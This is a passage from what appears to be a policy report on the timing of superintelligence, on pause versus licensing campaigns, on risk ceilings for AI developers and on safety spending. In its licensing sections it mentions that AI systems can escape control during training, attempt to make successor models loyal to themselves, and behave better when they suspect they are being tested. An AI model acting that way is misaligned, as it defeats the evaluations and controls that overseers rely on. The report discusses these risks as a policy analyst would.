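Bostrom agreed with several commenters that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary, but a higher figure would barely change the result. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the best delay with risk falling by 50 percent a year would be 1.5 years instead of 1.6. A much smaller benefit would make more difference. If AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, a ten percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year would justify a delay of about four years.

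The model's figure for ordinary mortality probably makes it favor launching too early. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of humanity, or more than 200 million people, would die in the first year of waiting. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent. The two rates differ because most people with decades to live will die in old age, and a launch before then could still save them. With the actual death rate in the rule, a ten percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is worth a delay of nearly five years, and delay becomes worthwhile once the risk falls by about 6 percent a year. Over a long delay, the people now alive would grow old and die at a higher rate, so 1/40 is less misleading for delays of several decades.

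Better medicine from other sources would also lengthen the best delay. Bostrom says that a breakthrough against ageing could push the best launch date back considerably, but one critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission matters because, if ordinary mortality fell to a tenth of Bostrom's figure, the best delay in the case with 10 percent yearly progress would rise from zero to 17 years.

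Bostrom's other refinements change the ten percent case less. At 50 percent a year, valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before barely changes the delay, which becomes 1.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 11 months.

The best launch date differs much more between people. At the same rate of progress, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch immediately, while a child with 70 years left should want to wait 2.4 years. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

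### Humanity's long-run survival

In Bostrom's model, as in Jones's, a ten percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of ten percent of people. The two are very different to anyone who cares about future generations, because only the first could leave no survivors to have descendants.

Suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving in the long run. Ordinary deaths during the delay are still tragedies, but they don't affect that chance. The cost of waiting is the risk that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before the launch. If *h* is that risk per year, the rule becomes

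*rP* = *h*(1 − *P*).

Bostrom credits a model of this form to Binder (2021). In this model, the right level of risk at launch is *h*/(*h* + *r*). Assuming *h* is 0.1 percent a year and the risk falls by 10 percent a year (*r*), it is worth delaying launch by about 22 years to reduce a ten percent risk to just under 1 percent.

| Yearly cut in a 10% risk | Best delay for people now alive (Bostrom's inputs) | Best delay for long-run survival (*h* = 0.1% a year) |
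|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 10 years |
| 5% | None | 32 years |
| 10% | None | 22 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 2.4 years |

Two people can agree on the risk and on the pace of safety work, yet one may want to launch today and the other to wait 22 years. At the present death rate, about 1.4 billion people would die during that delay. Anyone choosing between the delay and an immediate launch has to accept either those deaths or a ten percent chance that humanity ends.

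The assumed 0.1 percent a year is close to what Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply, which put the risk from everything except AI at about 7 percent a century. But nobody can measure this risk, and the best length of delay depends heavily on it. At half a percent a year the best delay falls from 22 years to 7.5, and at 1 percent to 1.4. The figure should also include any chance that AI systems already in use cause a catastrophe during the delay. People who think the world is becoming much more dangerous for reasons other than AI therefore have a good argument for a short delay, even if they care only about the long run.

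Binder noticed that a government fearing for its own survival, perhaps because of a nuclear-armed rival, faces a higher *h* than humanity does. If its *h* is 1 percent a year and safety work removes 10 percent of the AI risk each year, under the rule it should launch once the AI risk falls to 8.7 percent, whereas humanity should wait until it falls to 0.9 percent. Safety research that lowers the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent could then make things worse, because the government would launch when it would otherwise have waited. This is one reason to combine safety work with limits on who may launch.

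### The critics and Bostrom's replies

The paper surprised people who knew Bostrom for his work on preventing human extinction. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations and most of what living people want. It counts the length and quality of their lives but not their wish for humanity to continue. He doubts that an average person, offered a chance to live to 1,000, would accept even a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone in 2030. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That requirement treats "unacceptable" as a form of prohibition, and an estimate of life expectancy can't show that it has been met.

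Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's perspective as correct, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view, and he wanted to study the components separately. He agreed that people want their children to live happily, which favours waiting, but said they also want this for their parents, which favours speed. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in an analysis of long-run survival, which he had set aside and might never write. Kulveit also objected that the comparison with surgery leaves the patient no say, and Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from knowing the odds.

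Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, considered the perspective too implausible to deserve such a long analysis. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and that many leave large debts to their successors. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very far from indifference to extinction.

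Habryka's argument is stronger, because even a little concern for the future makes a much longer delay worthwhile. Another commenter recalculated Bostrom's delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. With an initial risk of 10 percent, the same sacrifice lengthens the delay from zero to more than six and a half years, which halves the risk.

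Some critics pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome. Bostrom's *P* covers only human extinction, and he suggests that people could tolerate a higher probability of misaligned superintelligence, since it might leave many of them alive. A commenter objected that a few powerful people, or the AI itself, might keep the survivors in permanent servitude. Catastrophe as defined here includes a permanent loss of human control, so anyone who applies Bostrom's rule to catastrophe has to decide how bad such a life would be. If that life would be worse than death, the best delay is longer than his figures imply.

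Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any policy, but he also writes unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, and he sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström fears that policymakers will remember the advice and forget the assumptions. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns how people may use the paper. The formula itself is sound, and it yields long delays when long-run survival is counted.

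### How much time politics can buy

In practice, the length of a delay depends on how much support it has. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by the political will they need. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and gains ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the United States government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses up its lead of two to nine months on safety work. In Plan D, the company has little interest in the problem, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

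The value of the extra time depends on technical tractability. Starting from a ten percent risk, and taking six months for Plan C and two years for Plan B, the remaining risk would be:

| Plan | Time gained | If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | If it cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 months | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| B | 2 years | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| A | 10 years | 3.5% | 0.01% |

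If safety progress is fast, Plan B achieves most of what Plan A would, and the much greater political effort behind Plan A lowers the risk by only another 2.5 percentage points. If safety progress is slow, Plan B lowers the risk by less than two points and Plan A by 6.5. Slow progress is therefore a reason to aim for an ambitious agreement if the concern is long-run survival, but a reason not to by Bostrom's standard, because too many people would die during the ten-year delay.

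### Which policy to work for

A policy can be right for governments to adopt and still be the wrong one for a particular person to work for. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan, also called Plan A, that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", as its co-author Thomas Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list, not a prediction. Even if governments should adopt such a plan, whether someone should spend the next two years campaigning for it also depends on how much the campaign would raise its chances.

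Leaving aside the policy's costs, the value of a campaign is the policy's risk reduction multiplied by how much the campaign raises the policy's chance of adoption. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a group can fund only one campaign. An international halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points, but the campaign would raise its chance of adoption by only three points. Licensing would lower the risk by two points, and the same money would raise its chance of adoption by 25 points. The licensing campaign would therefore lower the expected risk by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the halt campaign.

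- The campaign for a halt is worth 8 × 0.03, or 0.24 points of risk.
- The campaign for licensing is worth 2 × 0.25, or 0.5 points.

The group should work for licensing, although a halt would do four times as much good if governments adopted it. Campaigning for a halt would be the better choice only if it raised the chance of adoption by more than 6.25 percentage points.

The answer is different for people with more power. If the leaders of the United States and China could bring about either policy by agreeing to it, they should choose the halt, assuming its additional drawbacks mattered less than six percentage points of risk. They could not reject it as politically unrealistic, because their own refusal would be what made it so. The answer also depends on what others are already doing. If twenty groups are working on licensing and none on a halt, another group may add very little to the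 chance of licensing.

### Asking for more than one expects to get

Campaigners often reply that what is feasible depends partly on what people demand. Legislators who would have rejected licensing as extreme may accept it as a compromise once many voters want a halt. In the invented example, suppose the campaign for a halt also raises the chance of licensing by 15 percentage points. That reduces risk by another 0.3 points, bringing the campaign's total reduction to 0.54 points, slightly more than the campaign for licensing alone achieves. An increase of a little over 13 percentage points would be enough for the halt campaign to come out ahead.

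Bostrom accepts part of this argument. He suggests that calls for a pause, even if they fail, might increase funding for safety work as a more acceptable alternative. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress within days of Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban, which also fits the idea, though Amodei may well have been planning to do so anyway.

But a radical demand can also make a moderate one harder to win. Bostrom warns that a push for a pause could lead AI companies to unite defensively and sideline safety researchers, and that if people call for a pause in vain and no catastrophe follows, others may ignore them next time. If the campaign for a halt lowered the chance of licensing by 10 percentage points, the campaign's value would fall from 0.24 points to 0.04. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger for AI, and the answer probably depends on whether the public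 sees the radical and moderate campaigners as allies.

Feasibility also changes with events. A serious accident could make a halt possible within weeks, and governments would then need a treaty text and a working method for inspecting data centres. Preparing these takes much less political support than winning a halt now, and it doesn't compete much with a campaign for licensing. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for this kind of preparation.

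### Policies adopted by halves

Governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as its supporters wrote it. A halt might exempt military projects or bind only some of the countries that matter, which could shift development towards less careful or more secretive developers. Suppose the campaign for a halt adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a complete halt, but also adds 10 points to the chance of a partial one that raises the risk of catastrophe by one point. The campaign's expected reduction in risk falls from 0.24 points to 0.14. If the partial halt raises the risk by more than 2.4 points, the campaign increases the risk overall.

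Half-adopted licensing can fail in the way Bostrom describes, adding paperwork and slowing useful applications without addressing the real dangers. That would waste effort, but it would raise the risk of catastrophe only if people relaxed because they believed the problem was solved.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a supporter of a pause objected that many of the dangers Bostrom lists are dangers of a failed pause and are no argument against a successful one. This is correct as a defence of the policy, but campaigning for a pause also makes a failed one more likely, so someone choosing what to campaign for has to count those dangers too. Campaigners can reduce them by choosing carefully what to ask for. A law that takes effect only when China adopts a matching one is less likely to halt development in just one country, and a treaty that covers military projects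 from the start leaves no military exemption for development to move into.

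## Licensing and limits on permitted risk

Someone who finds a ten percent risk of catastrophe unacceptable under current conditions may still accept AI under better ones. Licensing fits that position because it blocks only the systems that developers cannot show to be safe enough.

Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) criticises the safety policies that AI companies began writing for themselves in 2023 because they let development continue until auditors find clear evidence of danger. In other high-risk industries, the company has to show that its plans are safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. If assessors cannot tell whether a system carries a risk of 0.1 percent or ten percent, a developer that has to prove safety must wait, but it could go ahead if the regulator had to prove danger.

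### How a licence would work

The law first has to define which systems need a licence. Most proposals use the number of arithmetic operations in training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unregulated. Miotti also proposes a cap at 10²⁴, and would require proof of safety for a band of systems below it. Both caps are strict, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, used four to five times as many operations. A law meant to let safe development continue would need a higher limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal that covers only the most advanced systems, which five to ten American firms produce.

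Inspectors can check the size of a training run before it starts, but size is an imperfect guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and under MIRI's thresholds, anyone could then build it without approval. The authority would have to keep lowering the threshold or add tests of what systems can do. It could quickly exempt weather models and other programs that clearly cannot cause a catastrophe.

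An AI system could escape control inside the company that built it, whereas a new drug endangers the public only when people take it. A licence required only for release could therefore come too late. The developer would need permission before training the system, before using it in its own research, and before selling access to it.

The evidence is usually a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails as systems become more capable. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to need plans for specific emergencies, such as a training run that produces a more capable system than predicted, and managers with the authority to carry out those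 plans.

In the AI Futures Project's proposal, several independent assessors get the same access as employees, and each estimates the risk a company will create over a coming period. The government takes a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. If three assessors put next month's risk at 0.1, 0.2 and 3 percent, the mean is 1.1 percent and the median is 0.2 percent, so under a 1 percent limit the company would have to stop if the government used the mean but could continue if it used the median.

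After a refusal, the developer can add safeguards, switch to a safer but more expensive design, or train something less capable, and then apply again. The AI Futures Project sees this flexibility as an advantage over just slowing down. If a company catches an AI system trying to make the next model loyal to that system, the company should take the system out of use until it has a remedy. The authority needs the power to compel this, and practice in using that power. Miotti proposes drills in which regulators time how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

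The law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed office would let dangerous products through. Under a licence, the developer would have to wait, and understaffing would delay safe products instead.

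### When a licence becomes a pause

If no developer can meet the standard, licensing halts all the development it covers until one can, but it changes almost nothing if the authority accepts weak evidence. Two supporters of licensing can therefore want nearly opposite policies, depending on the standard each has in mind.

An invented example shows how demanding a standard can be. Suppose a new system has a ten percent chance of being dangerous, and a test passes 90 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of dangerous ones. After one pass, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 2.4 percent. After passes on three independent tests, it falls to about 0.12 percent, but 27 percent of safe systems would fail at least one test. If all three tests miss the same dangerous systems, the chance after three passes is still about 3 percent. In that case, a standard of 0.1 percent would amount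 to a pause until someone invented a different kind of test.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift MIRI's proposed halt once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree that their methods work, misuse controls are strong, and a cautious, internationally monitored project exists to build advanced AI. That resembles a licence with a very high standard and a single applicant. Ordinary licensing differs mainly in letting any developer apply. The first to meet the standard gains a market that its competitors cannot enter, which gives companies a reason to pay for safety research and for lobbyists who argue that the standard is too high.

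### How much risk a ceiling allows

A risk ceiling defines "safe enough" numerically. The AI Futures Project's example limits each company to a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month. The group's scenario allows 18 months for the most dangerous stage of development. Over that period, one company at the limit would create a risk of about 17 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁸), and three would together create a risk of about 42 percent.

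Someone who judges a ten percent risk unacceptable would have little reason to accept a rule that permits 42 percent. To keep the total risk under ten percent over 18 months, the companies' combined risk would have to stay below about 0.58 percent a month.

| Total risk allowed | Monthly limit for all companies together, over 18 months | Monthly limit for each of three companies, over 18 months | Monthly limit for all companies together, over 30 months |
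|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 0.19% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.03% |

These figures depend on the companies' risks adding together. If all three relied on the same alignment method and it failed for all of them at once, their risks would overlap. The total could then be as low as 17 percent, but a regulator should not count on that overlap.

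The total risk also depends on how many companies there are and how long they take. Five companies at 1 percent a month would create a risk of about 60 percent in 18 months. Three companies would create the same risk if the ceiling slowed them down and the dangerous stage lasted 30 months. A cap on the industry's total risk would avoid both problems. The government would then have to divide the permitted risk among the companies, much as some governments divide permits to pollute.

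The AI Futures Project calls its example ceiling "enormously high" and contrasts it with the American limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It based the number on a cut in risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent in its scenario, which it thinks the United States could achieve without falling behind China. If "unacceptable" is meant comparatively, a ceiling that achieves this cut is a large improvement, but it does not meet any limit of ten percent or less.

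If Gan's version of the scenario is scaled down to a baseline risk of ten percent, the same ceiling would do little until the last of the 18 months, because three companies working at full speed would stay below a combined 3 percent a month. A ceiling has to be set relative to the baseline risk, so people who disagree about that risk will also disagree about the ceiling.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

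Governments will probably want to promise that safety rules won't delay AI too long, because a foreign rival could take the lead. Gan examined whether a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development. In his example, the ceiling is a combined 4.9 percent a month for three companies, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The companies therefore have 30 months to do what would take 18 at full speed.

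Whether any rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month limit depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard alone (the danger from merely running it) would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If research is as productive as Gan's fitted estimate and the companies devote all their computing power to it, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months as long as research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the estimate. Below that, no rule can meet both limits.

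The 0.57 is a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for building the system. In a plan Gan describes, the companies spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develop AI at the original full-speed pace, a year late. By then, development takes only an eighth of their computing power, and they put the rest into safety. Under this plan, the companies would keep both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as estimated. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

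At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed when research is as productive as estimated. Customers get nothing from these companies for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. A regulator who could be sure that research was at least as productive as estimated could instead choose a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, including about half of the value from the first two years.

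When Gan starts from a ten percent risk, the required productivity stays the same, but the matching ceiling falls to 0.37 percent a month for all the companies combined. The AI Futures Project's example is about eight times looser than that ceiling. With the same scaling, the 8 percent that remains after learning first becomes about 0.6 percent.

How companies comply matters as much as the ceiling itself. Gan also simulated companies that develop at full speed until they reach the ceiling, then slow down just enough to stay under it and move the spare computing power to safety research. The table assumes this safety research is as productive as estimated, and the right-hand column scales Gan's results to a ten percent baseline.

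| How companies stay under the ceiling | Risk from a baseline of 75% | Risk from a baseline of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down only when they reach it | 64.5% | 7.6% |
| Do 7.5 months of safety research first (the cheapest plan) | 8% | 0.6% |
| Do 12 months of safety research first, then put all spare computing power into safety | 2% | 0.2% |

Companies that slow down only when they reach the ceiling keep running systems that are already dangerous while they look for a solution. If research is half as productive, this approach raises the risk from 75 percent to about 82, or from ten percent to about 12, depending on the starting risk. If less productive research also makes full-speed development more dangerous, the approach still lowers the risk slightly, from 94 percent to 88. A licence should therefore require companies to do much of the safety research before development enters its dangerous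 stage, which an authority that only checks each month's risk would not ensure.

The ceiling is a weak guarantee of low total risk, so a regulator who wants to promise one has to cap the total as well. Thirty months at Gan's original ceiling would permit a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than the baseline. At the ceiling for the ten percent case, the total would be about 10.5 percent. The risks in the table are lower because the companies spend most of the period well below the ceiling.

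These results depend on strong assumptions: that companies obey, regulators can observe the hazard, computing power doubles every six months, and the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. They also assume that what researchers learn from early systems applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, learning first requires 2.2 times the theoretical minimum productivity, compared with 1.2 times in the main version. Because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, no government can currently know that it could keep both promises, but it can decide in advance which one to break. If it keeps the ceiling and research is half as productive as estimated, companies that wait until they reach the ceiling finish about 25 months late. If research is a quarter as productive, they finish about 52 months late, and the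 licence is then largely a pause.

### Objections

Nobody can yet measure the risk that a ceiling would limit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has published a risk report on the leading companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that it contains no numerical estimates of risk. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, and if dangerous models passed as often as safe ones, the regulator would learn nothing from a pass. Errors in the estimates would not cancel out, because the companies that got permission would disproportionately be those whose risk the assessors had underestimated. If three companies were each assessed at a ceiling of 0.19 percent a month but their real risk was three times as high, the total over 18 months would be 27 percent instead of ten.

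The authority can allow for such errors by setting the ceiling lower, or by refusing permission when the assessors disagree too widely. Both make licensing more like a pause. It could also regulate something easier to observe, such as the share of computing power that companies use to improve their models, but Gan points out that such a rule fixes the dates of development and leaves the risk uncertain. The AI Futures Project would begin with simple rules like this and move to risk ceilings once competent assessors exist, which makes sense because a government can count chips long before it can judge a safety case.

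MIRI objects that regulators do not know how to align advanced AI. Regulators can refuse applications without that knowledge, but they do need to recognise bad arguments and keep rejecting them for years while companies lose money and voters wait for new medicines. The objection is therefore more persuasive as a prediction that regulators will give in to political pressure. A treaty that bans training runs above a fixed size leaves officials less room to give in than a licence that depends on their judgment.

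A national licence does not bind developers abroad. A country can require one for any system sold to its citizens, which would cover foreign companies that want those customers, but not a secret government project. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the permitted risk at a level the United States could achieve alone, tightening it if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up. This protects the American lead, but it lets the least careful country influence how much risk the others allow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to certify each country's rules, and an agreement that denies advanced chips to countries without certification. That would give governments a reason to license their own developers, though a weaker one for a country that makes enough advanced chips itself.

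Large companies might use licensing to keep out competitors. Critics suspected this motive when Sam Altman, as head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. The concern is limited while licences are required only for systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build, which small companies cannot afford. It will grow if the authority has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Public funding for assessments and a simpler procedure for less capable systems would help smaller applicants.

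If a company chooses and pays its own assessor, the assessor has a reason to report a low risk, so the government should assign assessors and pay them from a common fund. The AI Futures Project warns that government officials could use risk estimates, which depend on judgment, to punish a company they dislike, whereas a limit on computing power applies to every company equally. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals would make such abuse harder.

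### The law in December 2026

The main American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

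On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

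The Accord falls far short of a licence. The auditors will check whether a company's controls work, but nobody has set a level of risk that those controls must achieve. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee is supposed to see that the company fixes it, but no outsider can stop the company from training or releasing the model. The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and the vice president also said he preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Still, the Accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and auditors who have spent a year inside these companies would be better prepared to assess licence applications.

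An executive order from earlier in 2026 has a similar gap. It lets companies give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities for a 30-day review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch.

In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to licensing. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and forbid them to deploy a model if they did not, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would create much of the machinery for a licence, but it does not set a level of risk that a model must stay below, leaving that standard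 for later. Senator Sanders's proposed pause and ban on superintelligence would go beyond licensing. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds detail and includes loss of control among the risks to assess. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

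The Act therefore requires evidence and lets an authority intervene, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a general-purpose model. Under the code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection against a system that escapes control during training.

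| Measure | Must developers take part? | Can an authority stop a system before release? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No |
| 2026 executive order on early access | No | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, if Congress passes it | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
| European Union's AI Act | Yes | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |
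| A licence | Yes | Yes, and before training if the law covers it |

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. Governments following this approach could prepare the inspectors, tests and secure access to companies that licensing requires, and leave the power to refuse licences for later. But if most of the danger comes in the last few months of a rapid acceleration, as in Gan's scenario, a legislature that waits for clear evidence may not have time to pass a law. It could instead pass a law now that takes effect when systems reach a specified capability, such as fully automating software engineering.

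## Spending more on safety

A developer that has to prove its system safe needs research that nobody has done yet, and someone has to pay for it. A ten percent baseline risk seems to justify spending a great deal on safety, but the right amount depends on how much that spending reduces the risk.

### Jones's formula

Having asked in 2024 how much risk is worth running for faster growth, Jones asked in 2025 how much to spend on lowering the risk if companies build AI anyway. In his model, people give up some of their income for ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end. They should keep spending until the last dollar brings a risk reduction worth no more than the consumption it replaces. This gives

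*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

- *s* is the share of income to spend on lowering the risk.
- *η* is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- *δ* is the risk of extinction.
- *v* is the value of the rest of an average person's life, measured in years of consumption.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones guesses that *η* is at least 0.01. With *η* at 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP. The calculation includes only people alive today.

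Jones's full model replaces the guess with a curve relating spending to risk. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of other assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the money barely reduced it.

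### Years and decades

The printed spending levels for a 1 percent risk are too high to pass the cost-benefit test they come from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, but cutting each person's risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000.

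This happens because the full model measures spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income, so it overstates the benefit tenfold relative to the cost. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. At a 1 percent risk, the corrected model recommends spending nothing, and more than four-fifths of the simulations would do the same.

The correction also means that the figures Jones printed for a 1 percent risk are right for a ten percent risk, the one this report considers. The next table uses them as ten percent figures.

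| Assumptions, with a baseline risk of 10% | Best spending per year for ten years | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 6.7% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk, not half | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 3.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 5.7% |
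| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% | 5.6% |

The best level of spending is lower if spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk than if it would remove half, because less money is needed. In every row, the remaining risk is far above any limit a safety regulator would set. At least on these assumptions, anyone who uses "unacceptable" to mean above such a limit cannot rely on spending alone.

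The model also leaves open what form the sacrifice should take. Jones's benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Most of that loss was activity people gave up, which is more like slowing AI development than funding safety research, and Jones's slides list slowing down as one possible way to lower the risk from AI. His figures are best read as the income worth giving up to reduce the risk, whether through safety work or slower development.

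### The ten percent case

With a ten percent risk, and all the spending done in a single year, the rough formula gives 0.01 × 0.10 × 180 = 0.18. Solving for *s* gives 0.18/1.18, or about 15 percent of GDP. If the spending lasts a decade, the value of a life has to be counted in decades too, so 180 years becomes 18 decades. The right-hand side is then 0.018, which gives about 1.8 percent of GDP a year. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson, 2026), so 1.8 percent is about $550 billion a year.

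That is still a ninth of the best level of spending in the full model, because the two calculations make different assumptions about how effective spending is. An *η* of 0.01 means that doubling all safety spending removes only 0.7 percent of the risk, or 0.07 of the ten percentage points. In the full model, *η* is 0.275 at the best level of spending. Nobody has measured either value. The rough formula also treats *η* as fixed, although the first billion dollars probably reduces risk more than the hundredth.

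It is easier to say whether any spending at all is worthwhile. Suppose money can remove half of a ten percent risk. Jones reduces the value of life from 180 years of income to about 120, because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because he discounts the future. Removing five percentage points is therefore worth 5 percent of 120 years, or six years of income. The first dollars are worth spending if they reduce the removable risk at a rate of at least one-sixth per year of GDP. With diminishing returns, this means a full year's GDP would have to remove about 15 percent of the removable risk.

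As printed, Jones's condition contains the extra factor of ten and gives one-sixtieth, or about 1.7 percent. The correct condition is stricter but still undemanding. A billion dollars is worth spending if it lowers the risk by at least about three chances in ten million. At a baseline risk of 1 percent, the condition is much harder to meet, since spending a year's GDP would have to remove about 81 percent of the removable risk. The baseline risk matters a great deal if spending reduces risk as slowly as the model assumes.

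The approximation behind this condition works well for the first dollar, but a related one for the best total is inaccurate when the answer is large. In the corrected ten percent case, it gives 40 percent of GDP a year, while the exact solution is 15.8 percent. Without the correction, the approximation gives 580 percent. Even 15.8 percent would be nearly $5 trillion a year, more than any research field could use. The model supports spending far more than now, but its exact percentages shouldn't guide a budget.

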